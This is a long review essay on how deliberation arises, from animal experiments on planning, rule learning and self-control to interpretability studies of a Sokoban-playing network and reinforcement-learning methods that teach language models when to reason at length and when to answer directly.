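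An animal can pause to think only if its options are far enough ahead. *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators in complex naturalistic environments* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020) simulated prey that had to reach safety without being caught. Some prey planned by imagining future moves, while others relied on habitual routes. Planning helped little in open surroundings or with a short range of vision, as in much of the sea. It helped most on land with scattered cover, where prey could see a predator from a distance and hide from it.

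Planning could therefore have become worthwhile after vertebrates moved onto land and began to see further. The simulations compare two methods that the researchers supplied. They show where planning has an advantage, but they can't show that this advantage caused planning to evolve.

### Rules in monkeys but not in pigeons

Researchers have also asked whether animals can base a decision on one feature and ignore the rest. *Categorization*, a review of animal studies, describes experiments by Smith and colleagues in which animals sorted circles into two categories by their stripes, which varied in width and tilt. In the rule-based task, only one of these features mattered, so an animal could sort the circles by stripe width alone. In the information-integration task, the animal had to combine width and tilt.

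The two tasks are otherwise equally difficult, because if we plot the circles on a graph of width against tilt, one task is the other rotated by 45 degrees. An animal that responds to each circle as a whole should learn both at the same speed, while one that can attend to a single feature should learn the rule faster.

People find the rule-based task much easier, and so did macaques. In the first 600 trials of each monkey's second task, macaques were right 90% of the time with the rule and 67% without it. Capuchin monkeys gave similar results. The advantage therefore does not require language. Pigeons showed no such advantage, with eight birds learning each task at about the same rate.

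The monkeys' advantage is more limited than ours. When macaques got feedback after every trial, they immediately applied the rule to circles unlike those they had trained on, as people did. When feedback came only at the end of a block of trials, people still applied the rule to new circles, but preliminary results suggest that macaques were much worse at this. Part of what looks like rule use in monkeys may therefore depend on immediate reward.

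Broschard, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Selective attention in rat visual category learning*, found the same pattern in rats as in pigeons. Rats have a prefrontal cortex and pigeons don't, so having one probably isn't enough to make the difference. Rats also seem to plan and to pause before difficult choices, so a species can pass one test associated with deliberate control and fail another.

Birds also differ within and between species, which makes it harder to say whether they have both processes. Castro, Albrecht-Buehler and Wasserman (2026), in *Focused and distributed*, found that individual pigeons differed in how narrowly they focused their attention when learning categories. *Mechanisms underlying speech sound discrimination and categorization in humans and zebra finches* found some evidence of more analytical learning in zebra finches that sorted speech sounds. Its authors call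 for tests on more species. Crows and parrots are good candidates because some of them rival primates on other cognitive tests.

As with the two lamp rules, both category tasks have the same policy complexity, so only a penalty on description length could explain why monkeys find one easier. If a brain describes circles by width and tilt, the easier task's rule needs only one number, the width at which the category changes, while the other task's rule must describe how width and tilt combine. A brain with no preference for those two features would have no reason to find the first rule simpler.

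This fits the results, but so does the simpler idea that monkeys can attend to one feature and pigeons usually don't. A single learner with selective attention would also show the advantage, so it doesn't require two processes. To test compression directly, an experimenter would have to vary a rule's length while keeping the number of relevant features the same.

### Resisting the obvious response

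In the largest comparison of species, *The evolution of self-control* (2014), MacLean and colleagues tested 567 animals from 36 species of mammals and birds on two self-control tasks. In the first, an animal repeatedly found food in one container, then watched the experimenter move it to another. Going to the old container was an error. In the second, the animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then replaced the tube with a transparent one, and the animal had to go round to the end again instead of reaching straight for the visible food.

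Species with larger brains tended to do better, and absolute brain size predicted success better than brain size relative to the body. Among primates, species with more varied diets also did better. This would make sense if finding many kinds of food requires flexible behaviour, though the comparison can't establish whether the varied diet or the flexible behaviour came first.

The two tasks measure different things. In the first, the practised response is wrong, so success looks like control over a habit. In the second, the animal practises the correct response with the opaque tube, so a strong habit would help it succeed. It must instead resist reaching directly. Experience with clear barriers could also help an animal pass without being good at self-control in general.

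Neither task shows whether an animal deliberates, or when it begins to, since an animal may be able to stop one response without thinking about the alternatives. The sample also included no reptiles, amphibians, fish or invertebrates. The studies of planning and pausing described above cover an even narrower range of animals, mostly rats and people, so they can't show whether selective deliberation evolved once or several times.

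### Dopamine that teaches repetition

In the repetition rule from *Habits without values*, a habit grows by a fraction of the gap between its current strength and 1 each time the animal takes the action. This gap is an action prediction error, and it is the same whether or not a reward follows. If a mouse turns left when its habit strength for turning left is 0.3, the error is 0.7. Once the strength reaches 0.9, the error is only 0.1.

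Greenstreet and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a signal like this in mice that chose left or right according to a sound. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum tracked the action prediction error instead of reward. The researchers manipulated this signal and showed that it strengthened associations between sounds and actions the mice had repeated.

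A mouse can't learn from action errors alone which actions are worth repeating. In the researchers' simulations, these errors did not lead to rewarding choices by themselves, but they made successful responses more stable when combined with a second system that learned from reward. This supports a division between a process that finds good actions and one that makes them habitual. However, the first process need not be deliberate, because model-free learning from reward would be enough.

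Other experiments show that dopamine does more than assign value. According to *Striatal and hippocampal contributions to flexible navigation in rats and humans*, stimulating dopamine neurons in rats could make the animals associate one cue with another without making either cue valuable in itself. Such learning could help an animal build a model of the world, so a dopamine signal that does not reflect value is not necessarily a sign of habit.

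This signal could also be used to test the repetition model against MDL-C in animals trained to turn left only when two lamps match. Practice should eventually reduce the action error to almost nothing under the repetition model, whereas under MDL-C with a heavy complexity penalty, the error would stay large no matter how much the animal practiced. Recording dopamine in the tail of the striatum during such a task could give the first direct evidence about whether animals compress their habits.

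## Do trained networks learn to deliberate when no second process is built in?

Researchers can't grow a rat's brain without its planning circuits, but they can train an artificial network that has no built-in planning component and then examine its internal computation. Deliberation might appear in such a network in two ways. The network might plan within the computation that produces each action, so that an observer sees only the action. Or it might learn to take thought actions, which change only its internal state and earn no reward themselves, before it acts on the world. A network that plans internally may do the same amount of computation before every action, in which case it has no separate trigger for deliberation. With thought actions, the policy determines at each step whether the network thinks or acts, so the network learns when to deliberate as part of learning the policy.

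### Plans inside a puzzle player

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on 900,000 levels by model-free reinforcement learning. The network had three layers of memory, each laid out like the board, and ran through them three times before every move. Nobody gave it the rules or a search procedure. It solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty, while another network with a built-in simulator solved 84%.

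Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour alone. In their most direct test, they made the trained network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The puzzle did not change, but the network solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels. A simpler network, whose memory had no such layout, did not improve with the delay.

Extra time might help a network for reasons other than planning, so Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for plans inside the network (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). They trained probes, which are very simple classifiers, to predict from the network's memory at each square which way the agent would next push a box off that square. These probes did far better than similar ones that saw only the board. Together, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the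 boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one.

To test whether the network used these plans, the researchers changed them. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, then added signals to the network's memory that meant "not this way" along the short route and "this way" at the start of the long one. Adding these signals to the third layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of cases and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random signals of similar strength produced these detours in only 27.8% and 4.1% of cases. This is strong evidence that the plans guide the agent's actions. The plans also appeared at about the same point in training as the benefit from standing still.

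In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how the network makes these plans. Its memory contains 59 maps of the board that mark where the agent or a box will move, most of them for a single direction. Small groups of weights extend a marked route by one square at a time and favour straight lines over turns. When a route meets a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, which lets another route grow. Clearing what these maps had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 maps cut it by 10.5%. When the researchers strengthened the route-extending weights by 40%, the agent solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

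The network uses the same few weights to extend routes everywhere on the board, which fits the argument that a search rule can be more compact than a list of moves. But its designers built it to apply the same weights at every square and reuse them over time. The result shows that such a network can learn to plan, not that pressure for short descriptions made it do so. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a network without memory, but they consider it an open question whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment.

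### Walking in circles to gain time

The Sokoban network does the same amount of computation before every move, so it can't directly spend more computation on a hard level, but it learned to do so indirectly by making extra moves. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, noticed that the agent sometimes walked in a small loop back to where it had started, without touching any boxes. Every step slightly reduces the reward, so training should have removed this habit if it had no use.

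Several results suggest that the agent loops to finish its plan. Most loops begin within the first five steps of a level, before the agent has made an irreversible push. The plan's accuracy averaged 51% at the start of a loop and 68% at comparable moments without one, and it then improved faster during loops than at other times. Making the agent wait six steps before its first move eliminated about three-quarters of the early loops. When the researchers retrained the network with an option to wait that lost less reward than moving, waiting replaced many of the loops.

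This is a learned trigger for deliberation, since the agent tends to delay when its plan is poor although nobody told it to. Some of the loops may be accidental, however. It is less clear whether the agent deliberates by search in the strict sense. The researchers found no sign that the network assigns a value to each of several plans and picks the best, so it may instead keep repairing one plan.

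With further training, the benefit of a forced delay slowly declined on medium levels after about 200 million training steps but held steady on hard levels. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the decline occurred because the network had become better at deciding for itself when to pause, rather than because it needed less deliberation on medium levels.

### Choosing when to imagine a route

Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, gave their agent the ability to plan but let it learn when to do so. The agent had 20 seconds to reach a goal in a small maze as many times as possible, starting from a new place each time. At every step it could either move, which took 400 milliseconds, or imagine a route of up to eight moves, which took 120 milliseconds. Imagining a route was therefore worthwhile only if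 it saved more than 0.3 moves on average.

After training, the agent used about 30% of its steps to imagine routes. It did so more often when it was far from the goal or had just started from a new place. Imagining a route that reached the goal made the agent more likely to take that route's first move, and imagining one that failed made it less likely. The agent collected fewer rewards when the researchers blocked imagination. It also collected fewer when they kept the number of imagined routes the same but shuffled their timing, so it had learned when imagining a route was useful.

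With this trigger, the agent doesn't have to calculate the value of computation each time. "Imagine a route" is one more option in the policy, so the agent can choose it as quickly as it chooses a move. But the agent needed eight million episodes to learn when to choose it.

The researchers also gave the maze task to 94 people, who paused for longer in the same kinds of situation. The correlation between a person's thinking time and the agent's probability of imagining a route was 0.19, falling to 0.07 after adjusting for distance to the goal. Thinking time correlated more strongly with distance itself, at 0.27. The agent's behavior therefore helps predict when people think, but mostly because people think longer and the agent imagines routes more often when the goal is far away.

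Recordings from rats gave some further support. Place cells in a resting rat's hippocampus sometimes replay a route through the maze. When the replayed route reached the goal, the rat's next move matched the route's first step 62% of the time, compared with 40% for other replays. This can't show that the replay caused the move, since a rat that already knew the way might both replay the right route and take it.

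### Why an ideal agent would never think

Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, ask why reinforcement learning would ever favour thought actions, which neither earn reward nor change the world. They extend the Markov decision process to a thought MDP, in which the agent has a thought state τ as well as a situation s. At each step it takes either an ordinary action a, which may earn reward and change the situation, or a thought action c, which changes only the thought state from τ to τ′. The values of the two options are

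$$q(s,\tau,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,E[v(s',\tau)] \quad\text{and}\quad q(s,\tau,c) = \gamma\,v(s,\tau'),$$

where v is the total reward the agent expects under its current policy. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so reward is worth less the later it arrives. The model assumes that no reward is negative, since otherwise an agent might think forever to put off a punishment.

The best possible policy therefore never includes thinking. If an agent thinks k times and then behaves in a way worth v, the delay reduces the value to γᵏv. The agent could have obtained the full v by behaving the same way from the start.

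But a policy that is still learning may benefit from thinking. Policy improvement, the step in which an agent switches to the action with the highest value under its current policy, selects a thought action when γv(s,τ′) is greater than the value of every ordinary action. Suppose γ is 0.9, the best ordinary action is worth 0.5, and a thought would put the agent in a state worth 0.8. Thinking first is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the agent thinks. Once practice has raised the value of acting immediately above 0.72, the agent acts without thinking first.

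Hanna and Corrado show an agent learning to think before it acts in a corridor of ten squares with a goal at one end. The agent starts with two thought states, one in which it always walks away from the goal and one in which it always walks towards it. After one round of policy improvement, an agent in the first state has learned to think before walking, by switching to the second state. After four rounds it walks directly when it is near the goal and still thinks first when it is far away, and after ten rounds it never thinks.

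The thought was useful only because the agent already had a good way of behaving that it wasn't using. If both thought states had led to the same behaviour, switching between them would only have wasted time. Initial abilities also affect whether an agent finds a reward to learn from. Suppose its usual behaviour reaches the goal 1% of the time, but after a certain thought it does so 20% of the time. If it has that thought on one attempt in ten, its overall success rate rises to 2.9%, so thinking makes the reward easier to discover.

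### Thoughts that call up old skills

To try this outside language, Hanna and Corrado trained agents in a 5 × 5 grid. An agent could move or output one of three letters, which had no effect on the grid. During pretraining, it imitated a player who output "A" before walking to the bottom right corner and "B" before walking to the top left. They then set a new task, "C", which was to visit the bottom right corner and then the top left, and rewarded the agent only for completing the whole task.

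The experiment compared four agents, with five runs of each. Two were pretrained and two started from scratch, and one agent in each pair could output letters. The pretrained agent with letters learned much faster than the rest. The pretrained agent without letters also made progress, but needed many more rounds of training. It could prompt itself by moving, because after two or three steps down it tended to keep going towards the bottom right corner. Neither agent that started from scratch learned the task.

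For the pretrained agent with letters, thought actions fell from about 30% of steps to about 15% and levelled off. The best episodes lasted 14 steps, so 15% is about two thoughts per episode. After training, the agent output "A", walked to the first corner, output "B", and walked to the second. Training had removed the unnecessary thoughts but kept the two that triggered its pretrained skills. To drop those too, the agent would have had to learn the whole route as a direct response to "C", which would have saved only two steps.

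The theory therefore implies that an agent with unlimited capacity and a fixed task eventually learns to act without deliberating. The experiment shows that this can take a long time even in a tiny world.

### Would limited capacity or new tasks preserve deliberation?

The proof assumes that an agent could do without thinking first whatever it does after thinking, but a real agent may lack the memory for that. Suppose an agent has 50 skills and each task needs two different ones in a particular order, so there are 2,450 possible tasks. An agent that can call up its skills by thinking needs to store only the 50 skills and a way of choosing among them. An agent that never thinks may need a separate routine for each task. With room for 500 routines, an agent could keep the 50 skills and store routines for its 450 most common tasks, like the earlier agent that stored only its most common mazes.

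A network may also be unable to do enough computation in one pass. There are about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose five four-digit numbers, so no network could memorise all their sums. It would have to calculate them, but a single pass has a fixed number of layers. Writing down partial sums spreads the calculation over several passes. In both cases, the network would keep deliberating for as long as the limit remained.

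Hanna and Corrado leave open whether limited capacity would preserve thinking, but the maze experiments offer some evidence. Jensen and colleagues trained networks with 60, 80 and 100 units. At the same level of performance, the smaller networks often imagined more routes, as we would expect if deliberation makes up for limited capacity. However, networks of every size imagined fewer routes as training continued.

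The same experiments suggest that new tasks are not enough to preserve deliberation. Training covered only about 3% of the roughly 273 million possible combinations of maze and goal, so most of the test mazes were new. The networks still became more reflexive with practice. All the mazes followed the same rules, and a network can learn quick responses that work for a whole family of tasks. New tasks would preserve deliberation only if they kept differing in ways that those responses didn't cover.

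Jensen and colleagues suspect that animals plan largely because they have too little experience to learn the best immediate response to every situation. People did well in the mazes right after reading the instructions, while the agent needed millions of episodes. If so, an animal's life could be far too short for practice to remove its need to plan. A direct test would vary a network's size and the variety of its tasks separately, and train it until its use of thought actions stopped changing.

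### Why did language models begin to reason at length?

Language models come close to the thought MDP. Designers commonly train them to reason by letting the model write freely before its answer, then giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The grader ignores the text before the answer, but that text affects what the model writes next, so it works as a series of thought actions. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the designers also supplied markers for the start and end of the reasoning and rewarded the model for using them properly. The model therefore learned how to use a space for thinking that its designers had provided.

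Hanna and Corrado tested whether language models have the abilities their theory requires. They asked 11 small open models to add five four-digit numbers. Accuracy ranged from 0 to about 7% with no intermediate steps, and from 28.5% to 96% when the prompt included the partial sums. This shows that the right thoughts can make a model much more accurate, as the theory requires. But the researchers supplied correct partial sums, so the models had only one addition left to do, and the test didn't measure how often a model would produce such useful thoughts by itself.

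The theory also helps explain why the reasoning does not shrink again with practice. Thought actions disappear in the thought MDP because delay reduces the reward. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, and the designers add no penalty for length, the discount factor γ is effectively 1. The proof then still shows that an ideal agent does not need to think, but it no longer shows that thinking would leave the agent worse off.

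This explains why long reasoning can persist, but not why it gets longer during training. Hu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing*, propose that the lengthening results from the shape of the routes a model learns. They treat two pieces of unfinished reasoning as the same state if the model would continue both in the same way, so reasoning becomes a walk through a network of states from a question to an answer. When two problems need the same next step from a shared state, training strengthens that step for both. When they need different steps, training tends to favor one, and the model loses the ability to solve the other problem.

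Over time, most states keep only one likely next state, though many routes still lead into them. The states form something like an inverted tree, in which routes from many questions merge on the way to a few answers. This tree has few shortcuts, so routes get longer as it grows to cover more problems.

Hu and colleagues compared three systems: a bare network of states with adjustable probabilities, a small language-type model trained on a sliding-tile puzzle, and a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. In all three, correct solutions first became shorter and then longer. They think the solutions shortened because unnecessary steps were dropped, and later lengthened because the tree grew. They could observe the tree only in the two small systems, because the larger language model has too many states to list.

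Their claim that limited capacity forces a model to merge its states is weaker. They estimate that a model with 14,000 parameters has room for roughly e¹⁴⁰⁰⁰ distinct patterns of behaviour, vastly more than the sliding-tile puzzle's about 64 million possible decision points. Limited capacity therefore can't explain the merging in that experiment. A simpler explanation is that different sequences of moves often lead to the same arrangement of tiles, from which the same moves are best.

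A simpler possible explanation for the change in length is that Hu and colleagues measured correct solutions, and a model solves harder problems as it improves. Suppose easy problems take 1,000 words and hard ones 3,000. If the share of hard problems among the correct solutions rises from 10% to 30%, the average length rises from 1,200 words to 1,600, even though solutions to the same problem are no longer than before. Tracking a fixed set of problems that the model could already solve would separate this effect from the growth of the tree.

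The inverse tree and the thought MDP are compatible, since the first describes the shape of the reasoning and the second addresses why training selects it. But they predict different results if a model skips some of its steps. If each step depends on the one before it and there are no shortcuts, removing a few from the middle should often ruin the answer. If extra thoughts persist only because they don't reduce reward, the model could drop many of them without harm.

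Hu and colleagues cite a finding that supports the importance of initial abilities. Wang and colleagues measured a model's uncertainty about each piece of text before and after reinforcement learning. About 80% of the pieces belonged to familiar sequences that the model was already sure of, and its uncertainty about these hardly changed. Most of the change was in the other 20%, where the model moved from one sequence to the next. Training on those pieces alone improved performance as much as training on all of them. Reinforcement learning seems to have mainly taught the model to combine things it could already do, much as the agent in the grid learned to output "A" and then "B".

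The best evidence for the inverse tree is an experiment on timing. Hu and colleagues briefly trained the language model to imitate its own correct solutions to hard problems, then returned to reinforcement learning. When they introduced the imitation training just as solutions stopped getting shorter, the model later solved more problems, especially when it had up to 64 attempts at each. When they introduced it after the tree should have become fixed, performance fell sharply and then recovered only to its earlier level. The tree account predicts this, because late imitation would disturb junctions that many routes share. But any account in which a model becomes more rigid with training would predict something similar, so the result is stronger evidence that the structure becomes fixed than that it is an inverse tree.

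## Does charging for thinking teach AI systems when to think?

A language model graded only on its final answer loses nothing by thinking longer, and it may gain. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) found that a single training step that rewarded correctness moved a model towards its thinking mode. Within each group of responses, the correct ones looked more like thinking than the wrong ones. But models think by writing tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token takes time and electricity. Developers therefore want models that think only when it helps.

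According to *DART* (2026), open-weight models from Qwen, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA and hosted services from OpenAI and Anthropic can either think first or answer directly. Some also let the user set a budget for thinking. Something still has to decide, for each question, whether the model should think first. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, describe the routing in commercial services such as GPT-5 and Claude as a black box. The methods below come from published work on open models, most of them small.

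### When is a direct answer better?

The simplest charge subtracts a small amount c for each token, so a response of T tokens earns 1 − cT if it is right and −cT if it is wrong. Let p be the chance of a right answer in each mode. Thinking is then worthwhile if

$$p_{\text{think}} - p_{\text{direct}} > c\,(T_{\text{think}} - T_{\text{direct}}),$$

which is the value-of-computation rule applied to text. If c is 0.00002 and thinking adds 5,000 tokens, it has to raise the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points.

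Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, use a flat bonus instead of a charge per token. They want the model to answer directly as often as possible without becoming less accurate than it was before training. Turning that condition into a penalty gives each response the score

$$A = \delta\,[\text{direct}] + [\text{correct}] - \bar{R}_{\text{ref}},$$

where each bracket is 1 if the description holds and 0 otherwise, and the last term is the original model's accuracy on the problem. Training favours a direct answer only if its accuracy plus δ exceeds both the accuracy with thinking and the original accuracy. With δ at 0.05, the model should think only about problems where thinking adds at least 5 points.

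Fang, Ma and Wang (2025), in *Thinkless*, give 1 for a correct direct answer, 1 − γ for a correct answer after thinking, and −1 for any wrong answer. Comparing the average rewards shows that the model should answer directly if

$$\frac{p_{\text{direct}}}{p_{\text{think}}} > 1 - \frac{\gamma}{2}.$$

With γ at 0.1, Thinkless's rule favors a direct answer only if it is at least 95% as likely to be right as an answer reached by thinking. This rule and AdaptThink's nearly agree on easy problems but differ on very hard ones. Suppose thinking solves a problem 4% of the time and a direct answer never does. The model answers directly under AdaptThink's rule, but under Thinkless's rule it thinks, perhaps for thousands of tokens.

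Whether thinking improves accuracy also depends on the model. *You Only Think Once* (2026) compared models that handle both images and text. Direct answers were at least as accurate as answers after thinking on two small Qwen3.5 models, but up to 16 points less accurate on InternVL3.5 models.

All these charges penalise running time, whereas MDL-C penalises the policy's description length instead. If a token charge teaches a model when to think, that supports the resource-limit explanation but is little evidence either way about compression.

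### Training the choice

AdaptThink starts from a model that thinks about everything, and trains it as follows:

1. A frozen copy of the model answers each problem several times, which gives the baseline accuracy.
2. For each problem, the model writes new responses. Half must begin with the marker that ends thinking, and half with a word such as "Alright" that usually begins it.
3. Each response gets the score A.
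4. An update makes high-scoring responses more likely, including the choice of mode at the start.

The second step is essential because the original model almost never skips thinking, so it would otherwise have no direct answers to learn from. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 40,000 maths problems. Across three tests, responses became 53% shorter on average and accuracy rose by 2.4 points. On MATH-500, a set of school competition problems, accuracy rose from 80.6% to 82.0% while the average length fell from 4,887 tokens to about 1,800. On the much harder AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 29.4% to 31.0% while the average length fell from 12,073 tokens to about 6,700.

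Thinkless first teaches a model to answer in two styles by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate the outputs of another. A large reasoning model supplies a long response to each question and a small maths model supplies a short one, and each response follows a marker that shows its style. Reinforcement learning then trains the model's choice of marker. Ordinary training averages over all the tokens in a response, so the marker, a single token, would have a weight of about 1/5,000 in a long response and 1/500 in a short one. Fang and colleagues give it a fixed weight instead.

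On MATH-500, Thinkless scored 81.8% with 2,555 tokens, compared with 86.1% with 5,675 for the original model. Choosing the mode at random on about half the problems gave 76.1%, so Thinkless had learned something about when thinking helps. But on GSM8K, a set of primary-school problems, a separate, larger model that sorted the questions did slightly better than Thinkless and used fewer tokens. On AIME, Thinkless used its thinking mode on every problem, yet its responses shrank from 18,063 to 7,099 tokens. The reward does not favour shorter thinking, so the reduction probably came from the distilled examples or the limits on length during training.

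### Why models settle on one mode

A model that learns to choose between thinking and answering directly tends to settle on one of them. A mode with a slight advantage gets more practice, which makes the model more likely to choose it, until the model stops trying the other. *Learning When to Think* (2026) points out that always thinking and never thinking are both stable under this kind of training, whereas a mixture is not. Suppose direct answers score better on 60% of questions and the model can't yet tell which ones. The easiest improvement is then to answer everything directly, but afterwards the model has no responses that used thinking from which to learn the exceptions.

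Penalizing thinking is not enough by itself to teach a model when to think, and designers also have to make sure it keeps using both modes. In *AdaThinking-E* (2026), a model soon stopped thinking altogether, however hard the question. In *Ada-RS* (2026), which dealt with calls to software tools, simple training on preferred responses left a model thinking every time. Designers prevent such collapse by forcing a balance of thinking and non-thinking samples, as in AdaptThink, or by treating the choice of mode separately from the answer, as in Thinkless.

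Kim and colleagues go further and train only the model's choice of first token. They first fine-tune the model on its own correct answers in both modes, then have it answer each question eight times with thinking and eight times without. Using only the first token in the updates cut the training computation to about 2% of AdaptThink's. Their version of Qwen3-8B averaged 62.0% on three maths tests with 9,202 tokens. It averaged 78.6% with 11,970 tokens when it always thought, and 43.4% with 3,308 when it never did.

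That is a large loss of accuracy for a modest saving, and on the hardest tests the trigger was hardly better than chance. The model used thinking mode on 56% of the AIME 2024 problems and got 52.9% right. Picking the same share at random would have scored about 53%, based on the original model's accuracy in each mode. On MATH-500, where difficulty varies more, the model scored 90.5%, compared with about 87% for random choice. These comparisons are rough because fine-tuning may have changed the accuracy of each mode. Another model, Exaone4-1.2B, used thinking mode on 25.5% of the MATH-500 problems but only 21.9% of the harder AIME ones.

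The reward may be part of the problem, because normalization cancels its preference for direct answers. The method multiplies the score for direct answers by slightly more than 1, which should discourage thinking. It then subtracts the average score for that mode and divides by the spread, which removes the multiplier because both have grown by the same factor. The resulting score reflects how a question compares with other questions in each mode, not how much thinking would help with it.

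### Charging for each thought

A flat bonus affects whether a model thinks but not for how long. Length penalties affect how much reasoning it does. ThinkPrune, for example, trains a model under a series of token limits, and Laser rewards it for meeting a target length. LC-R1 keeps enough of the reasoning to reach the answer and removes the rest.

Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, combine the two decisions and make the charge depend on difficulty. A correct direct answer earns an extra δ. A correct answer after T tokens of output in thinking mode earns that bonus multiplied by

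$$\lambda = e^{-\alpha T/\tau},$$

where τ is the average length of the original model's responses to the problem and α is 0.9 times its success rate. On a problem that the original model always solves, halving the response from τ tokens raises the multiplier from 0.41 to 0.64. If it succeeds only one time in ten, the same cut raises it from 0.91 to 0.96. The model therefore has much more reason to be brief on easy problems.

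Shim and colleagues compared these methods using versions of the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. In the table, a problem counts as solved if at least one of three attempts is right, so the scores are higher than those given earlier. GSM-Plus consists of school arithmetic problems with altered wording or numbers.

| Training | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens | GSM-Plus accuracy | GSM-Plus tokens |
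|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.0% | 14,195 | 79.4% | 590 |
| LC-R1 | 36.0% | 7,972 | 79.0% | 546 |
| ThinkPrune | 46.0% | 6,236 | 81.8% | 609 |
| Laser | 45.3% | 8,425 | 80.1% | 562 |
| AdaptThink | 44.7% | 5,806 | 83.6% | 716 |
| Thinkless | 46.7% | 11,023 | 85.8% | 1,799 |
| When2Think | 56.0% | 10,236 | 85.7% | 1,052 |
| DeepScaleR | 58.0% | 8,473 | 85.4% | 1,358 |

LC-R1 nearly halved the tokens used on AIME but lost 10 points, which shows that under-thinking can reduce accuracy. When2Think gained 10 points with 28% fewer tokens. But DeepScaleR, which was trained with reinforcement learning on the same collection of problems without an efficiency method, scored slightly higher on AIME and used even fewer tokens. Much of When2Think's gain may therefore come from further training on maths problems rather than from its charge for thinking. When2Think's clearest advantage over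 DeepScaleR in the table is on the easier problems, where it used 23% fewer tokens for about the same accuracy.

When2Think used its thinking mode more often on harder MATH-500 problems, from roughly 20% of the easiest to over 70% of the hardest. On the easiest, it used 619 tokens, compared with 1,199 for the original model, and still got 95.8% right. On AIME, it used thinking mode every time, so all the savings came from shorter responses. A larger version with 7 billion parameters used more tokens on AIME than its original model.

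*Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with up to 77.6% of MATH-500 problems answered directly and more thinking on AIME. The direct answers were also more accurate than those given after thinking. We would expect this from any trigger that sends the easy problems to the direct mode, so it doesn't show that thinking made answers less accurate.

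Penalising length can also make the two modes interfere with each other. *ADaPT* (2026) attributes this to rewards that apply to a whole response, because a push towards brevity affects long and short reasoning at once.

### Can a model turn slow reasoning into fast answers?

Distillation is the closest thing in this research to practice making a skill automatic, but neither example here condensed slow reasoning into short answers. The original model in the table learned to reason at length from about 800,000 selected examples produced with the help of a much larger reasoning model, and it used 14,195 tokens on AIME. Thinkless learned its short answers from a maths model that doesn't reason at length.

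Fine-tuning on reasoning of different lengths comes closer. Fang and colleagues tested one such method, CoT-Valve, at several strengths. On MATH-500, a mild setting reached 80.4% accuracy with 5,820 tokens, while the strongest reached 70.6% with 3,723. Imitating shorter reasoning shortened the responses but reduced accuracy much more than learning when to skip reasoning did. Training a model on its own shortest responses worked better in a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, where one such method cut length by 17.5% and raised accuracy by 0.8 points.

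None of these experiments isolates the change we would expect from practice, in which a model's direct answers improve because it has worked through similar problems slowly. Researchers could test for this by training a model on its own correct solutions with the reasoning removed, then comparing how well it answers new problems directly before and after training.

### Does length follow difficulty without a charge?

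Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, argue that models can adjust their effort even without a penalty for using more. They gave four models 3,000 logic puzzles. Each puzzle listed between 3 and 16 variables and the results of several trials. Exactly one pair of variables determined the outcome through a known logical function. The number of possible pairs rises from 3 with 3 variables to 120 with 16.

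DeepSeek-R1's reasoning grew longer roughly in proportion to the number of variables and trials. It was longest for the "exclusive or" function and its opposite, where a single trial rules out few pairs. The extra text was useful, because R1's accuracy stayed almost perfect as variables were added, while the accuracy of a related model that had to answer directly soon fell towards chance.

The models also changed strategy with the number of variables. They usually tested one pair after another when there were few variables, but tended to go through the trials and eliminate pairs when there were more. Elimination is efficient when each trial rules out many pairs. The Qwen models hardly ever used it for "exclusive or", where it helps less.

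This is good evidence that the models adapt to a problem, but weaker evidence that they weigh effort against reward. Writing out each check takes more text when there is more to check. The number of possible pairs and the number of trials explained only a modest part of the choice of strategy (pseudo R² of 0.16, where 1 is a perfect fit). Another language model classified the strategies and agreed with human labels on 86% of a sample. The researchers suggest that long reasoning may reflect a limited ability to keep track of information rather than a decision about resources. A more direct test would keep the puzzles the same and vary the penalty for length.

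### One objective for speed and accuracy

With every explicit charge, someone has to choose its size. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception*, propose an objective that sets it automatically. They want a model in training to reduce its errors as quickly as possible in real time, and simplify this to minimising the product

$$C \times T,$$

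where C is the error that better prediction could still remove and T is the average processing time, which grows with the length of the thoughts. A little more thinking raises T and may lower C. The product falls if the reduction in error per unit of time is greater than C/T, so this ratio acts as the charge for thinking.

Suppose C is 0.4 and thoughts average 1,000 tokens. Another 100 tokens are then worthwhile if they reduce the error by about 0.04. Once training has brought C down to 0.1, a reduction of about 0.01 is enough. As the model improves, a smaller reduction in error therefore justifies the same amount of extra thinking. This is the reverse of the rule from Keramati and colleagues, where an agent that is doing well loses more by stopping to think.

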